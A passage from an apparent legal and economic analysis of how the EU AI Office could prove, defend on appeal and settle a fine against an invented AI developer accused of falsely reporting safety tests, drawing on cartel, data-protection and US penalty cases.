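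The Court of Justice (2013) faced a similar argument in appeals over a cartel in switchgear, the equipment that controls the flow of electricity in grids. The engineering company ABB had reported the cartel and escaped a fine, while the Commission fined Siemens nearly €397 million. Mitsubishi argued that ABB's evidence served its own application for immunity. The Court replied that a company admitting a cartel exposes itself to claims for damages, and that it can lose its immunity if its information is false. The judges allowed the lower court to give less weight to the other companies' denials, since they had an interest in denying the cartel.

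Hitachi had disclosed a fact about how the cartel worked, apparently without realising what the Commission could infer from it. The Court of Justice agreed that this made the statement more convincing, because Hitachi could not have been tailoring its account to its own interests.

The lower courts had listed six signs of a strong statement, including that the speaker witnessed the events and had time to reflect. In 2013 the Court of Justice declined to treat these as a checklist. As in *Dalmine*, only credibility counts, and no rule limits the kind of evidence that can corroborate other evidence. Even statements by two companies that hoped for leniency can corroborate each other.

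By this reasoning, the best evidence in the invented case is the developer's own list of test runs. The company prepared it deliberately, knew that it could be fined for errors, and harmed itself by sending it. The memo, if genuine, resembles the Vallourec notes, because an employee wrote it at the time for colleagues. The engineer's messages to the AI Office are weaker, since an employee who accuses an employer is not admitting anything on the company's behalf. If the engineer also hoped for a reward from an American agency, that would be a reason to look for supporting evidence, much as ABB's hope of immunity was.

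### An evidence table for the memo

Before drafting its case, the AI Office can set out each element it has to prove and check which ones depend on the leak. The table covers a case in which the list shows no test runs, the developer's cloud invoices show no computing on the dates given in the safety assessment, and the sign-off emails contain no test results. In this case, the independent insider, who was at the meeting, is still anonymous.

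| Element | What the leaked memo shows | Independent record | What remains without the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model carries the heaviest duties | Nothing | The developer's notification to the Commission; its records of training compute | Full proof |
| The developer released it in the EU after 2 August 2025 | At most, a name and a date | The release announcement and sales records | Full proof |
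| The law required these tests | Nothing | The AI Act; the framework that the developer sent to the AI Office | A legal argument, as before |
| The developer presented the tests as done | That the assessment was false | The assessment itself | Full proof of the statement |
| Nobody ran the tests before the sign-off | A direct account by an author who could be mistaken | The list, the invoices and the insider's account | A strong inference from missing records |
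| Intent or negligence | That the manager knew | The sign-off emails; any internal rule on checking results | Negligence; intent only if the emails show knowledge |
| Duration | The date of the sign-off | The dates of the assessment and of any later tests | Full proof |

Striking out the memo weakens only two rows, but the case is mainly about those two. EU judges test evidence in much the same way. In the switchgear case, Mitsubishi complained that the Commission had withheld some incriminating evidence from it. The General Court ignored that evidence, concluded that the rest proved the cartel, and upheld the finding. The Commission had likewise argued in the steel tubes case that its findings would survive without the sharing key.

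The invoices matter most if the memo can't be used. In cartel cases where the Commission relies only on how companies behaved, a company can defeat the case by giving another plausible explanation for that behaviour. Where documents prove the agreement, the company also has to show that the documents are insufficient. A gap in a list of test runs is closer to evidence of behaviour than to a document recording the breach. The developer could say that it deletes old logs automatically, and that explanation might create enough doubt if the list were the only evidence.

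But even if the developer had deleted its logs, a cloud company's bill would still show the charges. If the developer ran its tests on its own machines, the Office would need another record that the developer could not easily have lost, such as the machines' scheduling data or the access records of the people who supposedly ran the tests.

The insider's account could help prove intent. Under *JFE Engineering*, a reliable statement that other evidence largely confirms may be enough on its own to prove a remaining detail, such as what the manager knew. But the witness in that case, Verluca, gave his name, and the insider has not. If the insider agreed to be named, the account could therefore support a finding of intent rather than negligence, which would probably mean a larger fine.

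The regulator must also prove how long the breach lasted. The Court of First Instance annulled the finding against Mannesmann for the period before 1991 and reduced the company's fine from €13.5 million to €12.6 million.

### Preliminary findings and the developer's reply

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission may open proceedings once it is considering a fine. It then sends the developer its written case, called the preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

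The developer's reply may not exceed 50 pages, in type of at least 12 points. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a developer could attach its test logs but not more legal argument. The Commission then either adopts a decision or closes the proceedings. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information.

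The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies normally get in competition cases. In the steel tubes case, described in the Court of First Instance's *Dalmine v Commission* (2004), the Commission sent its objections in January 1999 and gave the companies access to the file between 11 February and 22 April. The companies argued their case in person in June. The Commission dropped a parallel case about welded tubes in July and issued its steel tubes decision in December.

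Twenty-one days is short for a developer that has to search thousands of test runs for misfiled results. The AI Office would gain little by refusing a reasonable extension, because a developer that later found the results would complain to the judges that it never had time to search.

The Court of Justice held in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979) that a company must be able to comment on the truth and relevance of the facts alleged and on the documents used against it. The company has no right to question the Commission's witnesses during the investigation. In the switchgear case, Siemens complained that it had never questioned ABB's main witness, a former employee, although a New Zealand court had allowed him to be cross-examined about the same cartel. The Court of Justice rejected the complaint, noting that Siemens could have asked the General Court to call him but had not.

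In California the state would file a complaint rather than issue preliminary findings, and the developer would learn the evidence through discovery. State law lets a public body keep an informer's identity secret if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. But if the Attorney General needed the engineer to testify about where the memo came from, the engineer would have to appear in court and face cross-examination. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous is therefore more useful for suggesting questions to ask than for testifying.

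### Showing the file without exposing the source

The developer can ask for access to the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. The Commission then gives it every document cited in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. If the Commission cites a leaked memo, the developer's own managers will see it. Deleting names from the header would do little to protect the source, since the managers know who received the original.

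The rest of the file goes, in full, to a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The developer chooses them and gives their names to the Commission in advance. None may work for the developer or pass on the documents or their contents to anyone who has not signed the same terms. They may use what they read only for the AI Act case and related proceedings, so the developer could not use the file to sue the engineer for breach of confidence. An adviser who joins the developer or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

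These terms would protect a source better than open access, but would stop a lawyer who finds the leaked memo in the file from asking the client whether it is genuine. Within a week of getting access, the advisers may ask the Commission for a version they can show the client, but the Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where the client can't be defended without it.

Under Article 9(2) of the regulation, the Commission tells the "originators" of documents that it may give others access to those documents, and originators who supplied them voluntarily are treated as agreeing. An engineer who uploads a memo might therefore consent to disclosure without knowing it.

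Read literally, the rule may not cover the memo, because the memo's originator is the employee who wrote it, or the developer, and the engineer only passed it on. The rule fits the engineer's own messages to the inbox much better, since the engineer is their originator. No court has yet interpreted the rule. In any case, a source who agrees to access to a document has not necessarily agreed to the release of their name. The Whistleblower Directive generally requires a source's explicit consent before an authority reveals their identity, but it allows exceptions to protect the rights of the accused, and how far it binds the Commission itself is debatable.

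In exceptional circumstances, Article 8(4) allows the Commission to withhold a document even from the outside advisers, or show them a redacted copy, if the likely harm to the party that submitted it outweighs its importance to the developer's right to be heard. Dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution would surely count as harm to the engineer.

The balance depends on how much the Commission relies on the memo. If the case rests on the developer's own list and invoices, the leaked copy adds little, and the Commission has a good argument for withholding it. If the memo is the main proof that the manager knew, the developer's need to see it is greatest, and the Commission would probably have to either disclose it or drop the allegation of intent.

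In the case that began with Stanley Adams's documents, Roche first argued that the Commission had obtained the company's internal papers unlawfully, according to Donnez (1980) in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*. During the court proceedings, Roche withdrew the complaint and filed the same documents itself. By then Adams had spent nearly three months in custody.

Withholding evidence that helps the developer is riskier than withholding the memo. If the Commission withholds an incriminating document, judges can disregard it and decide whether the remaining evidence is enough. If it withholds a document that supports the defence, the company only has to show that the document could have been useful, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the switchgear case. It doesn't have to show that the decision would have been different.

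The engineer's messages could contain such evidence. Suppose officials asked whether the memo might concern an earlier draft of the assessment, and the engineer replied, "Possibly, I only joined the team in May." The reply helps the developer, but the mention of May could identify the engineer. The Office should give the developer the substance, for example that a source could not rule out an earlier draft, and leave out the date. Officials can prepare for this by keeping facts about the case and facts about the source in separate messages from the start.

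If the developer disputes a refusal to disclose a document, judges may have to examine it themselves. European Sources Online describes how steel-makers that the Commission had punished for a long-running cartel demanded confidential files. The Commission refused and instead gave the files to the court, with its reasons for withholding them.

The AI Office can avoid much of this by talking to the source before it sends the preliminary findings. It should explain what the developer and its advisers would see, and ask which details would identify the source. Ideally, it would explain Article 9(2) on the upload page, before anyone sends a document.

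### Choosing a measure that the evidence supports

The Commission can act before it has enough evidence for a fine. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows interim measures before proceedings open, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and a first examination of the evidence must point to a breach (a prima facie finding of infringement). In *La Cinq* (1992), a competition case, the Court of First Instance held that such a finding does not need the certainty of a final decision.

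The developer's list, with no tests on it, would probably be enough for a prima facie finding. It would not show urgency, because a model that nobody tested may still be harmless. To show urgency, the Office would need evidence about the model itself, such as an evaluation in which it completed many more dangerous tasks than the safety assessment reported.

A developer facing such an order could also dispute the Commission's power to make it. The implementing regulation is based on two provisions of the AI Act that authorise detailed rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. The developer could argue that such rules can't create a power to stop sales before proceedings begin. The Commission might reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model. No court has ruled on the point, so the first order of this kind should rest on strong evidence of danger.

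Corrective measures are a less drastic option. Article 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its general duties, to reduce a large-scale risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, without having to prove intent or negligence. The Commission can ask for steps to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The general duties it can enforce this way do not include the special duty to test the most capable models, but they do include keeping accurate documentation of how the developer tested its model. The Office could therefore ask the invented developer to correct its documentation, either by running the missing tests or by admitting that it hadn't run them.

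A request like this also makes a later fine easier to justify. Ignoring it, intentionally or negligently, is itself an infringement, with the same 3% ceiling on fines. The Commission would need to show only that it made the request, that the deadline passed, and that the developer did not comply. That case would not involve the memo or its source.

For the original breach, the Commission should seek a fine only for what it can prove without the memo. The evidence in the table shows that the assessment described tests nobody ran and that a manager was at least negligent in approving it. If the sign-off emails also show that the manager knew, the Commission can allege intent. If only the leaked copy shows this, leaving intent out would probably reduce the fine, but the four people who received the memo would be safer.

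## How the strength of the evidence decides appeals

If the Commission decides that the invented developer broke the AI Act and imposes the maximum fine of €300 million, the developer has two months and ten days to challenge the decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The judges can examine everything the AI Office did, including its first call with a source and its calculation of the fine. An American court might defer to a regulator's findings or disregard them, depending on how the penalty was imposed.

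### What judges re-examine

The General Court reviews both the law and the facts. In *KME* (2011), the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. They can't skip this check by deferring to the Commission's expertise. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they may cancel, reduce or increase them. Either side can appeal the General Court's judgment to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

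Courts rarely increase fines on appeal. In 2015 the Court of Justice raised a banana importer's cartel fine from €8.82 million to €9.8 million. It removed a discount that the General Court had given for useful information, because the importer had supplied the information only in reply to the Commission's request. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a developer will get no discount for answering a request for information, however helpful the answer.

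American courts review some agency decisions for "substantial evidence", which the Supreme Court defined in 1938 as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. A court applying this test may uphold a finding that it would not have made itself.

When a state sues for a penalty, by contrast, the trial court decides the facts afresh. California's Attorney General would have to prove a breach of SB 53 at trial. If the developer lost and appealed, the appeal court would check only whether substantial evidence supported the trial court's findings. A developer sued in California therefore has its best chance to challenge a leaked memo at trial.

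### Jarkesy and the FCC cases

Until 2024 the SEC could impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings. In one such case, it ordered George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, and his firm to pay $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries for the kinds of lawsuit that common-law courts used to hear. The Court reasoned that his case was of this kind because only those courts could impose a penalty meant to punish, and because the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

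The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which include immigration, taxes and patents. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, warned that the ruling could undermine more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court limited the effect of *Jarkesy*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, had penalised four mobile carriers over the sale of customers' location data, after news reports of abuses in 2018 led it to investigate. The penalties ran from about $12 million for Sprint to $80 million for T-Mobile. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a carrier that receives such an order can pay and go to an appeal court, which decides legal questions afresh but defers to the FCC on the facts. Or it can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue, and a jury then hears everything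 from the beginning.

The Court upheld this system by eight votes to one because the FCC's order does not bind anyone. The FCC can't collect the money, no interest accrues, and its findings carry no weight at the trial.

A company that thinks the agency misread the law can pay and appeal, as the carriers did, but one that thinks the evidence is weak does better to refuse payment. An agency may rely on an anonymous memo even if it is hearsay, and an appeal court might accept the memo alongside other material. In a jury trial, the government would have to authenticate the memo under the rules of evidence before jurors could see it.

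| Decision | How the next court treats the facts | Position of an anonymous memo |
|---|---|---|
| Commission fine under the AI Act | Judges re-examine the evidence themselves | Judges weigh it by its reliability |
| US agency order that binds the company | The court accepts findings that have substantial evidence | The agency may have relied on it as hearsay |
| FCC penalty that the carrier refuses to pay | A jury decides afresh | The government must authenticate it first |
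| Penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | The trial court decides afresh, and the appeal court defers to it | The state must authenticate it first |

*Jarkesy* does not affect the last row, because California and New York already have to sue. It matters more for a federal AI law, in which Congress could copy the FCC's system. An agency could then investigate developers and propose penalties, but the government would have to convince a jury before collecting them.

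### Why Intel and Qualcomm won

In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion. Part of the case concerned rebates that Intel gave Dell, HP, Lenovo and NEC on condition that they bought all or almost all of their processors from it. The Commission tried to show that a rival as efficient as Intel could not have matched the rebates without selling at a loss.

The answer depended on how many processors a customer could realistically have bought elsewhere. In an invented example, a computer maker needs 100 processors at $100 each, and gets $10 off each one if it buys them all from Intel. If it could move only 20 of them to a rival, the rival would have to charge $50 or less to make up for the lost rebate. If it could move 50, the rival could charge up to $80. A rival with costs of $60 per processor would lose money in the first case and make a profit in the second.

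Intel's evidence raised doubts about this share for Dell, and in 2022 the General Court held that those doubts counted in Intel's favour. According to the court's *The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine* (2022), the proof for HP did not cover the whole period of the alleged breach. For NEC, the Commission had applied results from a single quarter to the entire period. It had also miscalculated the value of some benefits to Lenovo. Intel won even though the court accepted that the rebates had existed.

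The AI Office would make a similar mistake if it found no computing charges in one week's cloud invoices and concluded that the developer had run no tests for six months.

The court annulled the whole fine because the Commission had set one amount for everything Intel did. The judges still thought Intel had broken the law by paying computer makers to delay or cancel products with a rival's chips, but they could not tell how much of the fine was for that. The Commission appealed and lost in 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024) confirms that the General Court does not have to look for other reasoning that could have saved the decision if the Commission did not set out that reasoning coherently in it. The Commission therefore can't repair a weak decision during the appeal.

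A regulator that loses on appeal can sometimes start again. In September 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376 million for the payments alone, and Noerr's *No clarity on exclusivity rebates* notes that Intel challenged that decision too. The General Court upheld the finding in December 2025 but cut the fine to about €237 million, 22% of the fine in the Commission's first decision.

Google's fine over its Android phone software fell by much less. In 2022 the General Court rejected one part of that case, partly because the Commission had refused Google a hearing on its economic analysis. But it found the rest sound and recalculated the fine itself, cutting it from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice upheld that amount on 2 July 2026, according to Di Somma, Gorgoni and Diotallevi (2026), in *Osservatorio*.

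Qualcomm, another chipmaker, won its appeal mainly because of how the Commission had handled the investigation. The Commission fined it €997 million in 2018 for paying Apple to use only its 4G chips, and the General Court annulled the whole fine in 2022. For some meetings and calls with other companies, the Commission had kept no record or only a note that didn't show what anyone had said, so Qualcomm could not find out whether those conversations contained anything helpful to its defence.

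The Commission had also narrowed its accusation from 3G and 4G chips to 4G chips alone without letting Qualcomm adapt its economic analysis. The evidence had a serious gap too, because Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for most of the devices in question, and the payments could therefore hardly have discouraged it from buying elsewhere. The Commission did not appeal.

Courts do not always annul a decision because a conversation went unrecorded. In the Intel case, the Commission had also failed to properly record an interview with a senior Dell executive. The Court of Justice found in 2017 that this broke the rules but refused to annul the decision on that ground, because Intel had received an internal note of the meeting and could not point to any sign that helpful evidence was missing.

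The danger for the AI Office is in its calls with the engineer and the second insider. If either expressed a doubt on a call and nobody wrote it down, the developer could argue that it had lost a possible defence. Recording every call is much easier than arguing about whether the AI Act requires it.

### Decisions that survived irregular or anonymous evidence

EU courts have tolerated evidence of doubtful origin more readily than gaps in the Commission's own file. The steel tubes decision survived although one of its documents came from an unnamed informant, and the decision in *Goldfish* survived although it used secret recordings. In both cases other evidence supported the disputed material.

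The banana importers lost their argument against the use of tax-police documents but still won a smaller fine. According to Raes and Sabbadini (2015), *Exotic Fruits (Bananas)*, the Commission had no document showing contact between the companies from 11 August 2004 to 19 January 2005. For those months it relied on statements by Chiquita, which had reported the cartel in return for leniency. The other companies disputed those statements, so the General Court required other evidence to support them, as in the steel tubes case. The court cut the proven duration from more than eight months to just over three, and the fine from about €8.9 million to €6.7 million.

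A similar gap could arise in the invented case if the engineer claimed that the developer had skipped tests for two years but the records covered only one model. The Commission could prove the breach for that model but would probably lose the rest of its case.

American courts sometimes accept improperly obtained evidence too. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), Los Angeles police had seized a bookmaker's records under a defective warrant, and the federal tax authority used them to calculate the tax he owed. The Supreme Court allowed this, reasoning that excluding the records from the federal government's civil case would do little to discourage unlawful searches by the police.

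### Appeals over AI and personal data

Courts have not yet reviewed a fine under the AI Act's rules on models, but they have reviewed data-protection penalties against AI companies. The most relevant is the €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. The Garante began investigating ChatGPT after press reports of a data breach in March 2023. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the breach and had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data.

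The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March without examining any of this. Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one country deals with that country's regulator in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. The judge accepted this objection, the first of OpenAI's ten, and so did not decide the other nine.

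The published judgment shows that the ruling did not overturn the substance of the Garante's decision, although the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported the day after the ruling that it had. The ruling does not show whether OpenAI broke the GDPR or how well the Garante had proved its case.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that were over before OpenAI's Irish office existed. The judge replied that the regulator's power would then depend on whether each breach had finished, a question about the merits that should come later. This concern is reasonable, but the ruling may leave no regulator able to punish such breaches. *Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the company had any connection there. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI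 developer under investigation by a dozen European authorities. On the judge's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all of those cases by opening a European office shortly before the first decision.

Developers can't use this tactic against a fine for breaching the AI Act's rules on models, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those rules. They could argue instead that the Act does not yet apply to an older model, or does not cover one still in testing. Like OpenAI's objection, these arguments could end a case before a judge looks at any evidence.

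Britain's case against Clearview AI has also depended on the regulator's powers. The American company collects images of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that British data-protection law did not apply. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the merits, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

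Clearview then appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). No judgment appeared to be public by early December. Clearview argues that the law covers only companies that monitor people's behaviour themselves, not companies whose customers might do so. More than four years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law.

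Delay can benefit a company even when the regulator wins. In 2020 the ICO fined DSG Retail, a British electronics retailer, £500,000 over a cyber-attack. A tribunal halved the fine, and DSG appealed again, disputing whether card numbers without names count as personal data in a hacker's hands. The ICO won that point in the Court of Appeal in February 2026, but a tribunal still has to apply the ruling to the facts of an attack that ended in 2018.

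TikTok, by contrast, lost its appeal in August 2026 against a £12.7 million fine for unlawfully processing the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*).

### How often fines fall

The Commission publishes its cartel fines both as imposed and as they stood after court rulings. For decisions between 2005 and 2009, the total fell from about €9.4 billion to about €7.9 billion, roughly a sixth. Since some companies did not appeal, the average cut among those that did was larger. No comparable figure exists yet for the AI Act.

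Success rates on appeal are a poor guide to the quality of all decisions, because companies choose which ones to challenge. In a hypothetical example, the Commission fines 100 companies. In 20 cases the evidence is weak, and an appeal would succeed 60% of the time. In the other 80 it is strong, and an appeal would succeed 10% of the time. If all 20 companies facing weak evidence appeal, but only 20 of the others do, then 14 of the 40 appeals succeed, or 35%. If all 100 companies appealed, 20% would succeed.

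The bias shrinks as fines grow. A company facing a very large fine may appeal even if it expects to lose, because legal costs are small by comparison. Companies that confessed in return for leniency have less to dispute and appeal less often.

A regulator's choice of cases also affects its success rate. If the AI Office pursued only cases with a full set of test records, it would rarely lose in court. But it might be dropping many sound cases that rest partly on leaks, and its success rate would not show this.

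### The developer's calculation

A developer should appeal if

expected cut in the fine + value of delay + value of avoiding a precedent > cost of the appeal

Suppose the invented developer faces the €300 million fine, and the Commission's case relies mainly on the developer's own list of test runs and its cloud invoices. The developer's lawyers estimate a 5% chance that the court will annul the fine and a 20% chance that it will cut the fine by a quarter. The expected cut is 5% + (20% × 25%) = 10% of the fine, or €30 million.

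The Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while a case is pending, but it charges interest if the company loses. If that interest is 4% a year and borrowing the money elsewhere would cost 6%, the developer saves 2% a year on the €270 million it still expects to owe, or about €22 million over a four-year appeal. A guarantee at 0.5% a year costs €6 million over the four years, so delay is worth about €16 million. A company with plenty of cash might gain nothing from delaying.

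The precedent is harder to value. Suppose that complying with the Commission's reading of the testing duty would cost the developer €50 million on later models, and the appeal has a 10% chance of overturning that reading. The precedent then adds €5 million to the expected value of appealing. Its value could also be negative, because if the developer loses, a court will have confirmed an interpretation that previously had only the Commission's backing.

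The total is about €51 million. If lawyers and managers' time cost €6 million, the developer should clearly appeal. Even without the value of delay or precedent, a 2% chance of annulment would cover the cost. With the same costs and a €15 million fine, like the one OpenAI faced in Italy, the chance of annulment would have to be 40%.

Defects in the Commission's case can make an appeal far more valuable to the developer. The probabilities in the table are invented, but their order follows the rulings described above.

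| Defect in the Commission's case | Chance of annulment | Chance and size of a smaller cut | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing serious | 5% | 20%, by a quarter | €30 million |
| Judges exclude the memo, but the list and invoices remain | 10% | 20%, by a quarter | €45 million |
| Part of the duration lacks evidence | 5% | 60%, by a quarter | €60 million |
| Only the memo shows intent | 5% | 50%, by 40% | €75 million |
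| Officials failed to record a call that might have helped the developer | 35% | 20%, by a quarter | €120 million |
| Only the memo shows that nobody ran the tests | 80% | None | €240 million |
| The model was on sale before 2 August 2025 | 95% | None | €285 million |

Losing the memo does little harm to the Commission's case if it has the developer's records, but without them it loses nearly the whole case. Officials can rule out the last defect by checking a release date before they open the case. Of the mistakes that do serious harm, the unrecorded call is the easiest to avoid, because an official can write a proper note in an hour.

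That mistake may also help the developer less than the table suggests, because the Commission can sometimes correct a procedural error and impose the fine again. In June 1994 the Court of Justice annulled a cartel decision against makers of the plastic PVC because the Commission had not formally certified the text. The Commission adopted a new decision six weeks later, and the court largely upheld it in 2002. If there is an even chance of a new fine of the same size, the expected cut in the row for the unrecorded call falls from €120 million to €67.5 million. A lack of evidence is harder to correct, especially if the developer has since deleted its logs.

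Delay matters more when the Commission orders a developer to change or withdraw a model. Clearview says the ICO's deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, so postponing the order may matter more to it than escaping the fine. But a case in the General Court does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. To keep selling its model during the case, a developer would have to persuade the court's president that the matter was urgent and that its argument was serious.

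For the €300 million fine alone, an appeal is worth about €45 million to the developer after costs, even when the Commission's evidence is good. A developer that did this calculation would settle before judgment only if the terms saved it at least that much.

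## Settling when the developer knows more than the regulator

The AI Office and the developer could settle the invented case before any decision by agreeing on a smaller payment, changes to how the company tests its models, or both. For simplicity, a settlement here means a sum of money, since a promise to run €40 million of extra tests costs the company about as much as a €40 million payment. Economists have modelled this kind of bargaining since the 1970s, mostly for private lawsuits. They find that two sides can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both when one knows something the other does not.

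### When both sides agree on the odds

Suppose both sides believe there is a 50% chance that the Commission will impose the €300 million fine and successfully defend it in court. Fighting to the end, including the reply to the preliminary findings and any appeals, costs each side €15 million. The expected fine is €150 million, so the developer expects to lose €165 million including its costs, and the regulator expects to gain €135 million after its costs.

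Any payment between €135 million and €165 million leaves both the regulator and the developer better off than fighting. Whatever odds they agree on, this range is €30 million wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. The amount they settle on depends on who controls the bargaining. In *Settlement*, a survey of these models, Daughety and Reinganum (2012) show that a side able to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer captures the whole saving. A regulator in that position would demand €165 million, and a developer would offer €135 million.

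Two sides that agree on the likely outcome may still not settle early. Hubbard (2018) shows that a defendant may do best by stalling until the other side has spent money on filing a lawsuit, even if neither side has private information. A developer might likewise ignore informal approaches until the Commission opens proceedings.

If each side is more optimistic about its own case than the other side is, the settlement range shrinks and may disappear. A regulator that puts its chances of winning at 60% won't accept less than €165 million, and a developer that puts the regulator's chances at 45% won't pay more than €150 million. With these costs and this fine, such a gap prevents a deal once it exceeds ten percentage points.

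Daughety and Reinganum question whether optimism alone can explain failed talks. A rational negotiator who learns that the other side sees the odds differently should consider what that side knows and adjust. People don't always do this, and laboratory experiments have found that negotiators lean towards the view that suits them. Vasserman and Yildiz (2019), in *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, model two optimists and find that, if they have not already settled, they do so as soon as public information about the case arrives. A court ruling on the testing duty in another developer's case could have that effect here. But the two sides may also disagree because the developer knows more than the regulator.

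### The regulator's best demand

Suppose talks begin early, when the AI Office has the memo and a supporting insider but not the company's records. The developer knows what the sign-off emails say and whether another team ran the tests and filed the results elsewhere. Officials know neither, and depending on what the records show, the Commission's chance of sustaining the fine could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Assume that officials consider every chance in that range equally likely, and that the developer already knows all the evidence they hold.

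In *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, Bebchuk (1984) studied a bargain of this kind, in which the less informed side makes one final demand. Economists call this screening because some types of opponent accept the demand and others refuse it. Here F is the fine, p is the developer's own chance of losing, and S is the demand.

1. The developer compares paying S with fighting, which it expects to cost pF plus its legal costs. It pays if S is no higher than that. Every demand therefore has a cut-off: developers with a chance of losing above it pay, and those below it fight.
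2. If the Office raises its demand by €3 million, which is 1% of the fine, the cut-off rises by one percentage point. The Office collects €3 million more from every developer that still pays.
3. Developers within that one point now fight. The Office would have received pF plus €15 million from each of them, and now expects pF minus €15 million, so it loses €30 million on each.
4. Every one-point slice of the range contains the same number of developers. Raising the demand therefore pays as long as more than ten slices lie above the cut-off, because ten times €3 million is €30 million.

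The best cut-off is ten points below the top of the range. In general, if b is the highest chance of losing that officials think possible:

cut-off = b − (both sides' costs ÷ F)

S = cut-off × F + the developer's costs

Here the cut-off is 80% minus 10 points, or 70%, and the demand is €225 million. Developers with chances between 20% and 70%, five-sixths of the range, refuse it. If the formula puts the cut-off below the bottom of the range, the Office instead demands the most that every developer would pay.

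| Demand | Share of developers that settle | Regulator's average receipts after costs |
|---|---|---|
| €75 million | 100% | €75 million |
| €150 million | 58% | €122 million |
| €225 million | 17% | €137.5 million |
| No settlement offered | 0% | €135 million |

A demand low enough for everyone to accept would bring in little more than half as much as fighting every case, because the developers with the worst records would pay far less than they expected to lose. The best demand would bring in only €2.5 million more than fighting every case. The estimate that 83% of developers would fight that demand assumes that officials know very little and that a fight costs each side only 5% of the fine, so it is not a forecast. Fewer developers would fight if most of them had chances of losing close to the middle of the range.

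The developers with the best defences refuse to settle, including any that did run the tests. Daughety and Reinganum find a similar result in a model of plea bargaining, where innocent defendants choose trial. A regulator that settles with the weakest defendants will therefore lose a larger share of its remaining cases. In this example, its average chance of winning falls from 50% across all developers to 45% among those that refuse to settle.

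### Evidence that makes settlement more likely

The formula also shows which kinds of evidence help the two sides settle. In the table, the fine is always €300 million and each side's costs are €15 million.

| What officials have | Range of the developer's chance of losing | Demand | Share that fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo and an insider | 20% to 80% | €225 million | 83% |
| Some of the company's records | 35% to 65% | €180 million | 67% |
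| The full records, with mixed contents | 45% to 55% | €150 million | 0% |
| The full records, with damaging contents | 65% to 75% | €210 million | 0% |
| Another damaging witness, but still no records | 40% to 100% | €285 million | 83% |

The witness in the last row raises every developer's chance of losing by 20 points, and the Office raises its demand by €60 million. The gap between what the developer knows and what the officials know stays the same, so the same share of developers refuses to settle. The company's full records may help or hurt the Office's case, but they remove most of the officials' uncertainty about it. Every developer settles once the range of possible chances of losing is no wider than both sides' combined costs divided by the fine, which is ten points here.

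An official deciding what to do next should therefore ask whether a piece of evidence would give the Office information the developer already has. The test logs, cloud invoices and sign-off emails would do so, but a second leaked copy of the memo or an insider who only repeats the accusation more forcefully would not. Evidence that only worsens the developer's odds is still worth having because it raises the amount the developer would pay to settle, but it does not prevent a contested case.

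Suppose the records let officials place each developer in one of six bands, each ten points wide, from 20–30% up to 70–80%. Everyone then settles, for €75 million in the lowest band, €225 million in the highest, and €150 million on average. The Office collects €12.5 million more per case than it did with its single demand. Developers also gain €12.5 million on average, because they no longer pay to contest cases. Collecting the records early is worth up to €12.5 million per case to the Office, far more than a request for information costs.

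### Why the developer may keep its records to itself

A developer whose records clear it may be able to avoid all this by showing them. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1989 model by the economist Steven Shavell in which the better informed side can prove its position at no cost. Everyone with a good case does so, the other side treats silence as a sign of a bad case, and nobody goes to trial. If some people cannot prove what they know, the other side cannot tell them from people hiding a bad case, and some cases go to trial. A developer that ran its tests but lost the logs would be in that position.

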